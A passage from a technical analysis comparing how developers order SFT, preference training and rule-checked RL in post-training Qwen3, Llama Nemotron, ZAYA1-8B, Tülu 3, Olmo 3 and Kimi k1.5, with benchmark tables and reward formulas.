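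| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The AIME score fell by 2.4 points, 1.9 of them in the SFT stage, before any preference reward. The remaining 0.5 may be noise, because Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, which leaves a standard error of up to about 1.2 points on the difference between two such averages. The 1.9-point drop is less likely to be noise, though it could be. It also fits the evidence from other experiments that SFT overwrites more than RL does, and it happened even though the reasoning examples came from the model itself.

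In coding, by contrast, the LiveCodeBench score fell 1.2 points in the SFT stage and 1.5 in general RL, so the last stage accounts for slightly more than half of the decline.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, a trade-off they say they chose to accept for versatility. They didn't test the conjecture, for instance by adding mathematics problems to the last stage and checking whether the loss went away.

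In non-thinking mode, however, the same network's AIME score rose from 28.5% to 31.0% during general RL, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 50.4% to 54.6%. The network therefore can't have lost much mathematical or scientific knowledge. If the small declines in thinking mode are real, it more likely lost some habit specific to long reasoning.

The flagship may not have had this loss. It scored 85.1% on AIME 2024 at the end of reasoning RL, and the finished model scored 85.7%. The first figure comes from a training run and the second from the final evaluation, so the settings may have differed, but there is no sign of a decline like the one in Qwen3-32B.

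General RL raised ArenaHard, the closest thing in the table to a measure of preference, by 4.4 points. ToolUse rose by 15.1 points, and accuracy at switching modes on request rose from 88.7% to 98.9%. The largest gains came on skills that a program can check, partly because ArenaHard had already reached 86.8 before any preference reward was used and had less room to rise. Still, these results look more like the effect of broad final-stage training than of preference training in particular.

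### The Qwen3 models that skipped all this

The six smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from the two flagships instead of going through reasoning RL and general RL. They were first trained on the flagships' answers in both thinking and non-thinking modes. In the second step, on-policy distillation, each smaller model generated its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those the flagship assigned to the same text.

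Alibaba compared this second step with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics and code questions. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% under RL but rose to 93.3% under distillation, so the student seems to have learned approaches from the teacher that it didn't find on its own.

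Distillation also transfers the effects of preference training. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model scores 91.7 on ArenaHard in thinking mode, compared with 93.8 for Qwen3-32B, though it never trained against a reward model. It learned its teacher's style by matching the teacher's probabilities. For most of the family, then, the question of which reward comes last applies only to the teacher's training.

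### Llama Nemotron

NVIDIA, the chip maker, published three recipes in one report. Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Nemotron*, cover Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion), all of which derive from Meta's Llama 3 models. Each first went through SFT on data from a collection of 33 million examples. Mathematics and code made up 97% of that collection and chat about 0.1%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning examples. After that the recipes diverge:

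| Stage | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | None | None | GRPO, until convergence |
| Instruction-following RL | None | RLOO, under 120 steps of 128 prompts | RLOO, under 120 steps of 128 prompts |
| Preference training | Offline RPO, two rounds of up to 400 steps, batch size 512 | Online RPO, two rounds of 500 steps, batch size 64 | GRPO, 30 steps, batch size 288 |

NVIDIA used reasoning RL only on Ultra because computing power was limited and its early experiments, like DeepSeek's, showed that small models gain more from distillation than from RL. Ultra was the only model NVIDIA wanted to push past its teacher, R1, and SFT on R1's answers could only bring it close to R1's level.

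Ultra's reasoning RL sampled 16 answers to each of 72 prompts at a time. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged whether each answer matched a supplied one, which could be a number, a sentence or a paragraph, so the reward wasn't strictly rule-checked. A separate check covered the format. NVIDIA removed every question that Super already got right at least 75% of the time and ordered the rest from easier to harder. The run took about 140,000 H100 hours, or roughly ten days on 576 chips. NVIDIA started it from an earlier SFT checkpoint instead of the highest-scoring one, because it found that the earlier one ended up better after RL.

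The short instruction-following stage helps restore ability lost during SFT. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which Super derives, scores 92.1 on IF-Eval, but Super scored 81.9 after SFT. NVIDIA generated prompts with one to ten detailed instructions each and had a program check the answers. The stage is therefore rule-checked, although its prompts aren't reasoning problems. The algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. NVIDIA found that the stage improved results on reasoning benchmarks as well as instruction following.

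Preference training comes last in all three. Llama Nemotron Super trained on prompts from HelpSteer2, a public set of general requests, with rewards from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an existing NVIDIA reward model. It used an online version of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO, meaning that the model wrote fresh answers as training went on. RPO sets a target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers in proportion to the difference in their reward scores, so a near-tie changes the model only slightly. This gives RPO some protection against exaggerating near-ties, as GRPO can.

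Two rounds of preference training raised Llama Nemotron Super's ArenaHard score from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA reports that scores also rose on every other benchmark it used except IF-Eval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, code or science, and Bercovich and colleagues speculate that preference training helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

NVIDIA saw gains in coding after giving Llama Nemotron Super 1,000 steps of pure preference training, which does not fit well with the view that preference rewards erode reasoning. In DeepSeek's published test run, coding performance fell as the helpfulness reward rose. One possible reason for the difference is that Super never had reasoning RL, so it had less finely tuned skill to lose. NVIDIA also picked checkpoints by their scores on some of the reasoning benchmarks, which makes any before-and-after comparison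 look more favorable. NVIDIA later made preference RL the first RL stage in Nemotron-Cascade.

These are the reasoning-mode scores after SFT and after all later training. NVIDIA tested Nano on only the first half of AIME 2025.

| Benchmark | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.5 → 54.1 | 63.8 → 66.7 | 66.4 → 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.5 → 61.3 | 63.3 → 67.5 | 74.6 → 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.6 → 47.1 | 50.0 → 60.0 | 60.4 → 72.5 |
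| LiveCodeBench | not given | 40.9 → 45.5 | 60.6 → 66.3 |
| IF-Eval | 69.9 → 79.3 | 81.9 → 89.2 | 83.2 → 88.9 |

Super gained ten points on AIME 2025 without any reinforcement learning on mathematics. That is only three problems on a 30-problem exam, and NVIDIA warns that such scores vary between runs, but the other reasoning scores also rose.

NVIDIA made the final Super by merging several checkpoints, which means combining their weights, rather than using the output of the last stage alone. It had found that training for instruction following could make the model worse at conversation, and vice versa, so it chose a merged version that did reasonably well on both. That version scores 88.3 on ArenaHard. NVIDIA didn't merge the other two models because the results were mixed.

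Ultra's preference stage is the shortest here, at 30 steps. It used GRPO with 8 answers per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.001, the same coefficient as DeepSeek's. The reward model scored 8,640 answers if the batch size of 288 counts answers, or 69,120 if it counts prompts. Either total is a small fraction of what Ultra's reasoning RL must have used. The finished model scores 87.0 on ArenaHard, but NVIDIA gives no score from before the stage, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the stage contributed.

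With reasoning switched off, Ultra's AIME 2024 score also fell, from 46.7% after SFT to 20.0% in the finished model. The table leaves out this drop, and NVIDIA doesn't discuss it. The SFT version may have kept reasoning at length in its visible answers when told not to, and later training may have removed that behavior. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, from which Ultra derives, also scores 20.0%.

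For Nano, "preference training" mostly refers to the method, in which NVIDIA sampled answers from the model, formed training data from them, and trained the model on that data offline. The first round was meant to make switching between reasoning and non-reasoning answers more reliable, and the second to improve instruction following. The IF-Eval score rose by 9.4 points with reasoning on and 12.2 with it off. The AIME 2025 score fell by the equivalent of two-thirds of one problem.

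### ZAYA1-8B

Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B is a small model built for reasoning, with 8.4 billion parameters, of which about 0.76 billion are active for any one token. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe four RL stages after SFT:

| Stage | Steps | Tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 232 | Mathematics and puzzles | Rule-checked |
| Adaptive puzzles | 400 | 400 problem generators | Rule-checked |
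| Mathematics and code | 848 | 384 steps on a general mix, then 464 with more code | Rule-checked |
| Behavioural RL | 384 | Chat, then instruction following | Reward model, later combined with a check |

Much of the work in the first three stages went into finding problems that the model solved only some of the time. The 84,604 warm-up prompts exclude any that the model had solved more than 75% of the time. In the second stage, each generator starts at a difficulty where the model succeeds about half the time. It moves up a level when more than 70% of the answers in a group are right and down a level when none are. Answers at this stage ran to around 50,000 tokens.

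The third stage, which Zyphra regards as the main source of new ability, adds exercises built from programming-competition problems. The model predicts what a program will output, rebuilds a program from its test cases, or looks for an input that breaks a faulty one. In this stage and the first, some prompts contain the ends of several earlier attempts at a problem, and the model has to write one improved solution. This prepares it for Zyphra's answer-time method, in which the model writes many attempts in parallel and then combines them.

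These stages don't use GRPO's usual scaling. Instead of dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, Zyphra divides by their mean:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / mean(r).

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, Zyphra's version gives a correct answer an advantage of (1 − p)/p, whereas standard GRPO gives it the square root of that. At a success rate of one half, both equal 1. When only one answer in 16 is right, Zyphra's version gives it an advantage of 15 and standard GRPO gives it 3.9, so Zyphra's version gives rare successes on hard problems far more weight.

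Washbourne and colleagues put all of this first because they want to get as much capability as they can out of verifiable tasks before they apply preference and instruction-following rewards. They offer little argument for this order. They did not compare it with another, and they report no test of what each stage contributes.

Zyphra's behavioural RL starts with one pass through 80,000 chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers. Two passes on instruction following come next, the first with simple prompts and the second with harder ones. In these passes, an answer that fails a check for following instructions gets zero, and an answer that passes gets its reward-model score. This is meant to keep fluent answers that ignore the user's request from scoring well. NVIDIA trained for instruction following first and preferences second, and found that the second stage undid part of the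 first. Zyphra combines both in a single reward, which seems the better design, though nobody has compared the two directly.

The reward model has more influence on training when more answers pass the gate. In an invented example with four answers to one prompt, two break an instruction and score 0, while the other two score 0.6 and 0.7. GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.99, −0.99, +0.84 and +1.15, so the 0.1 difference between the two good answers' scores becomes a gap of 0.31. If all four pass, with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the same 0.1 difference becomes a gap of 2. The stage therefore gradually turns into preference training as the model learns to follow instructions.

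That example uses the standard deviation because Zyphra returns to it for behavioural RL. Dividing by the mean would make little sense for reward-model scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise, and this is the one stage where the reward is noisy. This stage also lacks the earlier stages' bonus for shorter correct answers, so if the reward model scores longer answers higher, nothing in the reward counteracts that. No stage has a KL penalty. Zyphra instead limits how far the policy moves in this stage by ignoring tokens whose probability has shifted too far since the model sampled them, and by using the lowest learning rates of the cascade.

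Zyphra calls this final phase short and lightweight, and it makes up a fifth of the RL steps, but it involves a large number of answers. Zyphra gives a batch size of 128 prompts with 16 answers each for every stage, which comes to 786,432 answers over 384 steps. That is nearly four times the most that DeepSeek could have generated in its 400 preference steps. The true total may be even higher, because the published numbers don't quite fit together. One pass through 80,000 prompts at 128 per step would take 625 steps, but the entire behavioural stage has 384. Perhaps each step contains more than one batch.

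Over the four stages from SFT to the finished model, ZAYA1-8B rose from 68.3% to 89.1% on AIME 2026, from 66.6% to 85.6% on IF-Eval, and from 46.7 to 63.0 on a creative-writing benchmark. Only LiveCodeBench has published scores from just before and after the last stage, behavioural RL, and it went from 65.0% to 64.8%. The sampling settings may have differed, but this is decent evidence that behavioural RL did not seriously harm coding. The published scores don't allow the same comparison for mathematics, because Zyphra's headline results, including 91.9% on AIME 2025 with the parallel-attempts method, come from the checkpoint before behavioural RL, and its tests of the finished model use the 2026 exam.

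### How much of each last stage is preference training?

Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model with 13 billion active, has the final stage furthest from pure preference training. Its recipe follows the same outline as Qwen3's, with SFT and RL for reasoning, then SFT and RL for what Tencent calls "all scenarios". The reasoning RL uses 150,000 problems, according to the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026). The final stage covers 16 sub-topics and uses more than 30 scoring services. For most tasks, a language model compares the answer with a reference. Rewards for tool use come from rules that check format and correctness, while rewards for creative writing combine comparisons between pairs of answers with automatic checks on instructions. Tencent doesn't publish scores from between the stages.

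The 2026 date on that report is misleading. Tencent released the model with a technical report on 27 June 2025, according to the download page, *Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct*, which lists almost exactly the same benchmark results as the 2026 version. The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning* also describes tuning for reasoning first and for broader uses afterwards. The recipe is best read as a close contemporary of Qwen3, not as evidence of what developers were doing in late 2026.

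In their last stage, Llama Nemotron Super and Ultra are rewarded only according to the preferences that one reward model predicts. The first part of ZAYA1-8B's behavioural stage works the same way, until the gate is introduced. Qwen3 is closer to Hunyuan-A13B, because it uses its reward model only for requests that rules and references can't handle. For a request with a word limit, Qwen3's final reward may well have come from a program that counts words. Alibaba doesn't say how many requests the reward model handled.

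The stages that relied most on preference rewards also varied widely in length, from 30 steps for Ultra to 1,000 for Super. NVIDIA reports that Super's only loss was in instruction following, which suggests that preference rewards aren't reliably harmful after a few hundred steps. Qwen3-32B lost a little in coding, even though its last stage also made heavy use of rules and reference answers. These cases suggest that the number of steps alone is a poor guide to whether preference training will do harm, but they can't establish a safe length because the four developers used different models, reward models and algorithms.

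Preferences also influenced Llama Nemotron before the last stage. Super and Ultra began as Instruct versions of Llama, which Meta had already trained to be assistants. When NVIDIA built its SFT collection, it used DeepSeek-R1 to generate several answers to each general prompt and kept the ones that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored highly. NVIDIA later used the same reward model for Super's preference training, so its scores had already shaped the data before the first RL step.

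## Why does Tülu 3 put preference training before rule-checked RL?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, uses the opposite order: SFT, then preference training, then RL on rule-checked rewards. It did this for Tülu 3, a family of open assistant models from November 2024, and again for its Olmo 3 reasoning models a year later. Its main reason is that RL worked better in its experiments when it started from a model that had already been through preference training. Both times, that training was DPO on fixed pairs of responses, so the results are weak evidence about running RL against a reward model first, as NVIDIA later did in Nemotron-Cascade.

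Tülu 3 isn't a reasoning model, because it answers without writing out long reasoning first. But Ai2 coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for Tülu 3's last training stage, and other developers adopted the recipe. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 at Ai2, lists OLMo 2 and the SmolLM models among those that used it, though SmolLM3 stopped after DPO, without the RL stage.

### What went into each stage

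Ai2 started from Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models and added a 405-billion-parameter version in January 2025. The SFT set has 939,344 examples. About 36% are mathematics and 15% code, and the rest includes real user conversations, safety prompts and text in many languages.

For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected answers to each prompt from several models, including its own SFT model. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The top-rated answer became the preferred one and a lower-rated answer became the rejected one. This produced roughly 270,000 pairs for the 8B model and 335,000 for the 70B. Ai2 also changed the DPO loss by dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens, written |y|:

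−log σ( (λ/|y⁺|) log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − (λ/|y⁻|) log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

Without dividing by the number of tokens, an answer's length strongly affects its contribution to the comparison. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens contributes 10 and an answer of 100 tokens contributes 1. After the division, both contribute 0.01.

The RL stage is much narrower. It has 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 requests with instructions that a program can check. An answer earns 10 points if it passes its check and none if it fails. Ai2 used PPO, with roughly 100,000 sampled answers for the 8B model and 400,000 for the 70B. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as the 204,800 answers DeepSeek could have sampled in its 400 preference steps. For the 405B model, Ai2 used only the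 MATH problems.

### Fixed pairs compared with a reward model

DeepSeek's reward model scored the answers R1 wrote during training, so R1 could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Tülu 3 could not do this during DPO because GPT-4o had finished rating the answers before DPO began, and nothing scored new answers as the model changed.

DPO can still overoptimise, as the 2024 scaling-law work on DPO found. If GPT-4o tends to favour confident answers, the preference pairs will contain that bias and the model can learn it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports that stopping early is important in preference tuning, and treats the number of pairs as a setting to tune. But the optimisation pressure from DPO stops when the pairs run out, while a reward model can keep scoring new answers as long as training continues.

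R1 and Tülu 3 differ in method as well as order, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing step counts doesn't help either. At 128 pairs per update, Tülu 3's smaller DPO set takes about 2,100 updates, five times as many as DeepSeek's preference steps, but none of those updates uses answers generated during training.

### Ai2's tests of the RL stage

Ai2 tried RL on the word problems from both the SFT model and the DPO model. Both runs reached about the same rule-checked reward, but the run from the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The stronger starting model also usually gave better results on the test benchmarks. This is the direct support for placing DPO before RL, but it is an incomplete test of order because Ai2 didn't apply the same DPO stage to a model that had finished RL.

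Another test added a reward model's scores to the rule-checked reward. Using the checks alone worked better, and the added scores mostly made the average benchmark results noisier. Ai2 did use a reward model in this stage to initialize PPO's value network, which estimates the expected score. The value network affects how efficiently the policy learns, but not which answers are rewarded.

Ai2 also varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that PPO maximises is

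reward − β × KL,

and Ai2 tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. With 10 points for a correct answer, a β of 0.1 means that one pass pays for a KL of 100, while a β of 0.01 lets it pay for 1,000. The looser settings allowed the policy to drift further, and the runs that drifted most tended to have lower average scores across the whole set of benchmarks. So a perfectly accurate check can still be overoptimised, in the sense that the model passes more checks while getting worse at other things.

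Training on checkable instructions risked teaching the model to follow only the kinds of constraint it had seen. Half of the RL prompts used kinds that also appear in IF-Eval, such as a required number of paragraphs. Ai2 wrote a separate test with new kinds of constraint to check whether the skill carried over. The models it tested, including other developers', did far worse on this test than on IF-Eval. A high IF-Eval score may therefore mean that a model was trained on a particular list of constraints.

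### What each stage added

Ai2 published scores after every stage. Each cell gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after RL, in percent.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IF-Eval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
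| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

DPO produced most of the gains after SFT, on math as well as chat. The 8B model gained 12.2 points on MATH after SFT, 10.5 of them from DPO. But DPO also lowered the two smaller models' safety scores by more than five points each, and RL didn't recover those points.

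RL then slightly improved scores on almost everything it targeted. It didn't reduce the chat score at any model size, although its data included no open-ended chat. On this evidence, a short rule-checked stage with a penalty for drift can follow preference training without undoing it.

The 405B model is the exception on mathematics. RL raised its MATH score by 7.4 points, against 1.7 and 0.7 for the smaller models, and Ai2 points out this larger gain and compares it with DeepSeek's findings on scale. But DPO had just lowered the 405B model's score by 3.5 points, so nearly half of the gain was recovery, and its RL run used only MATH problems. The comparison across sizes is therefore too uneven to show that larger models benefit more from RL. The result does illustrate a practical advantage of putting rule-checked RL last, since a developer can use it to repair a loss from the preference stage.

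### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same three stages to Ai2's own base models, and RL again improved the scores. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO, so the RL stage no longer needed a reward model to initialise PPO's value network. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran OLMo 2's post-training for a study of memorised data. Its DPO stage took 2,905 updates, the same number as in Ai2's training log, and two RL stages followed.

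Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, comes in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Its SFT set has about 2.3 million examples with long reasoning, many of them written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 kept DPO as the next stage but changed what the model learns from the preference pairs.

Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a judge's ratings. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. No person or judge compared the two answers, and Ai2 assumed that the larger model's was generally better. This method is called delta learning. The final set has 200,000 prompts.

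Ai2 chose DPO because imitation had stopped working. The SFT model got worse when it was trained to copy more Qwen3-32B answers, but improved when the same kind of answers were paired with poor ones. Imitation trains the model to reproduce everything in an answer, including habits no better than its own. DPO trains it on the difference between two answers, so what they share largely cancels out and the model learns something closer to the difference between good and bad reasoning.

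In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the comparison of starting points and again found that RL improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This supports putting DPO before RL. But Olmo 3's DPO stage is largely another round of reasoning training, so the result doesn't show whether a model should learn human preferences before or after mathematics.

### A wider last stage

Tülu 3's RL covered mathematics and instructions. Olmo 3 Think's has 104,869 prompts in four areas:

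| Area | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | Match with a reference answer |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | Score from 0 to 1 by a judge |

The judge is Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. For some chat prompts it compares the answer with a reference, and for others it scores the answer alone. A neural network therefore scores the answers to a fifth of the prompts, so it is only roughly true that Olmo 3 ends on checks. Its final stage is closer to joint training on both kinds of reward, in which most prompts are checked by rules.

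Ai2 also loosened the constraints on the policy by removing the KL penalty from its RL method, a modified GRPO. Ettinger and colleagues say that this didn't cause overoptimisation or instability. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. It also drops groups in which every answer earns the same score and samples more prompts to fill the batch.

Ai2 trained the 32B model for 750 RL steps for its first release in November 2025, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Data Phoenix puts the extension at 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, so the 1,550 extra steps took close to 20 minutes each. Almost all of that time goes to generating answers. In a typical run, Ai2 spent about 1,000 seconds per step on generation and 125 on the update, with the two running side by side. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing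 time, while performance was still improving.

### What extended RL did to chat

The scores for the 32B model cover both stopping points. IFBench is a harder test of checkable instructions than IF-Eval, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | 750 RL steps | 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
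| IF-Eval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, and RL erased the entire gain. Ettinger and colleagues put the usual variation between repeated runs of their AlpacaEval test at about 1.2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the fall. The score fell by 4.4 points in the first 750 steps and 5.1 in the next 1,550, which suggests that the decline was slowing, though two checkpoints are too few to show the shape of the curve. The PopQA score followed a similar path and ended below its level after SFT.

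This is the best evidence for the objection that a long final stage of rule-checked RL can erode the style learned in preference training. It is more striking because the RL data included chat. One possible reason is that, without division by the standard deviation, small differences between a judge's scores produce much weaker updates than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The chat data may therefore have had little effect on how the model changed.

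The styles that the judges score highly may matter too. The preferred answers in the DPO stage came from Qwen3-32B, which scores 75.6 on AlpacaEval in Ai2's tests, so some of the DPO gain may have come from a Qwen-like style that the AlpacaEval judge scores highly. RL didn't directly reward that style on mathematics or code. Ai2 didn't test either explanation.

The 7B model doesn't show the same loss. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 43.9 after SFT to 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after RL, though the last gain is within the noise. Tülu 3's scores didn't fall either. This order can therefore erode chat quality but doesn't always, and the 32B results suggest that the erosion grows with the length of the RL stage.

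It is harder to say whether the 32B model became less helpful. AlpacaEval is the only chat benchmark in Ai2's set, and it measures which answer an AI judge prefers. Over the same extended run, the model became much better at following instructions. IFBench rose by 20.5 points between the two releases, and IF-Eval, which had fallen during DPO, rose well above its pre-DPO score. The gain on IFBench, the harder test, also lessens the concern raised in Tülu 3 that such training only teaches a fixed list of constraints, though the RL data did include practice constraints designed to go with IFBench. Safety improved by 14.8 points between the releases even though the RL data has no safety category, and Ai2 doesn't explain why. A user who wants a table with exactly five rows would probably prefer the longer-trained model, while someone who wants a pleasant conversation might prefer the DPO checkpoint.

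Stopping at 750 steps would have kept about half of DPO's chat gain but would have given up 5.6 points on AIME 2025 and the large gains in instruction following. Ai2 made the longer-trained version its flagship. It offers a separate line for everyday chat, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning.

Olmo 3's Instruct models keep the same order. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports that they branch off after the reasoning model's SFT stage and then go through their own SFT, DPO and RL. The shared stage improved their mathematics and code without making their answers longer. Their DPO data is closer to ordinary preference training because it adds judge-ranked pairs, multi-turn conversations, and length controls that favour short answers. Chat makes up 29% of their 171,950 RL prompts, compared with 20% for Olmo 3 Think. VentureBeat reports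 that Ai2 reused the 7B recipe for the 32B Instruct model in December 2025.

Ettinger and colleagues say that the Instruct models stayed brief through RL while their performance improved. So at least one trait from the preference stage survived a final stage that relied mostly on checks. Brevity may be easier to keep than other aspects of style, because a short answer can pass a check as well as a long one, and a mathematics reward doesn't increase when a model writes more working than it needs.

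Ai2 might have tested that with a later model, but different people now run its post-training work. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert writes that he never got another big post-training project going there after Olmo 3, though colleagues did other work in spring 2026. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. Since that release is training infrastructure, Olmo 3.1 remains the latest Ai2 model whose stage-by-stage scores can inform the choice of order.

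## What do Kimi k1.5 and later joint recipes do instead of a final preference stage?

Moonshot AI published the recipe for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same week that DeepSeek released R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised training, one RL stage on problems with known answers, and then a stage that teaches the model to reason more briefly. The main text describes no preference RL. Developers who wanted a learned reward began to run it alongside the rule-based checks in a single joint stage. In 2026, several of them switched to training separate specialist models and merging them.

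### Kimi k1.5 from start to finish

The SFT set for k1.5 had about a million text examples, half of them general questions, and another million with images. For writing and general questions, annotators ranked several answers from an early model and then improved the best one, so k1.5 learned people's preferences by imitating these examples. For mathematics and code, Moonshot sampled answers and kept those that passed a check.

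Moonshot AI then gave Kimi k1.5 a light warm-up on a small set of long solutions that included planning, checking steps and trying another approach when one failed. Alibaba later did much the same for Qwen3.

Before RL, Moonshot removed problems on which bad reasoning can easily reach the right answer. It dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions outright. For general question answering, it had a model guess each answer without any reasoning, and threw out the prompt if any of eight guesses was correct. If a single guess succeeds with probability g, the filter removes the prompt with probability

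1 − (1 − g)⁸.

The filter has a 90% chance of removing a question if the chance of a lucky guess is one in four, and about an 8% chance if it is one in a hundred. It therefore removes most of the questions on which RL would reward lucky guesses.

For code, the reward came from test cases, and Moonshot had to generate many of them itself. A generated test was kept if at least seven of ten known-correct programs gave the same output on it, and a problem was kept if at least nine of the ten then passed all its tests. Of an initial 1,000 contest problems, 323 met this standard.

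A simple text match can reject correct math answers, because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Moonshot therefore trained two judge models to check answers against a reference, each on about 800,000 examples. The "classic" judge reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs a score. The other writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the classic judge was right 84.4% of the time and the reasoning judge 98.5%, so Moonshot used the reasoning judge for RL.

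The accuracy gap between the two judges widens when they score groups of answers. If errors are independent, the classic judge gets all eight verdicts in a group of eight right only 26% of the time, against 89% for the reasoning judge. Both are neural networks, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit their errors, but they were built to recognise correct answers and do not score style.

### The update rule and the shortening stage

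Moonshot's RL method samples a group of answers, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For each answer y with reward r, it minimises

( r − r̄ − τ log[π(y)/π_old(y)] )²,

where r̄ is the group's average reward, π_old the policy at the start of the current round, and τ a constant. The expression reaches zero when the answer's log-probability has moved by (r − r̄)/τ, so each round has a finite target. At τ = 1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies their relative odds by 2.7, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.1. Near-ties stay small, which mattered little for k1.5's right-or-wrong rewards but matters more for Kimi K2, which reused the method with a softer reward.

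The RL stage also includes a reward for length. Among the answers to one problem, each gets

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

except that a wrong answer never gets more than zero. Suppose the answers run from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. Before any weighting, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gains 0.5 and a correct answer of 6,000 loses 0.5, while a wrong answer of 2,000 gains nothing. Moonshot switched this term on only after an initial period, because it slowed learning early in training.

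In k1.5, shortening takes the place that preference training occupies in R1. Moonshot tried four ways of turning its long-reasoning model into a brief one:

- averaging its weights with those of a model that answers briefly;
- sampling eight answers per problem and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one;
- DPO, with the shortest correct answer preferred over longer ones, including correct answers at least 1.5 times as long;
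- a further RL phase with the length penalty and a much lower cap on answer length.

The DPO option trains on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer chosen only by length and correctness rather than by anyone's preferences. The RL version performed best relative to its answer length, scoring 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. The full long-reasoning model scored 77.5%.

Moonshot's benchmarks for k1.5 cover exams, mathematics, code, images and checkable instructions. They don't test open-ended chat, so they can't show whether omitting preference RL made the model less pleasant to use.

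### Why train on both rewards at once?

In a joint stage, each batch mixes prompts of different kinds, and each prompt goes to its own scorer: unit tests for a coding task, perhaps a reward model for a request for a poem. The update is then roughly a weighted sum,

update = (1 − q) × (update from checked prompts) + q × (update from model-scored prompts),

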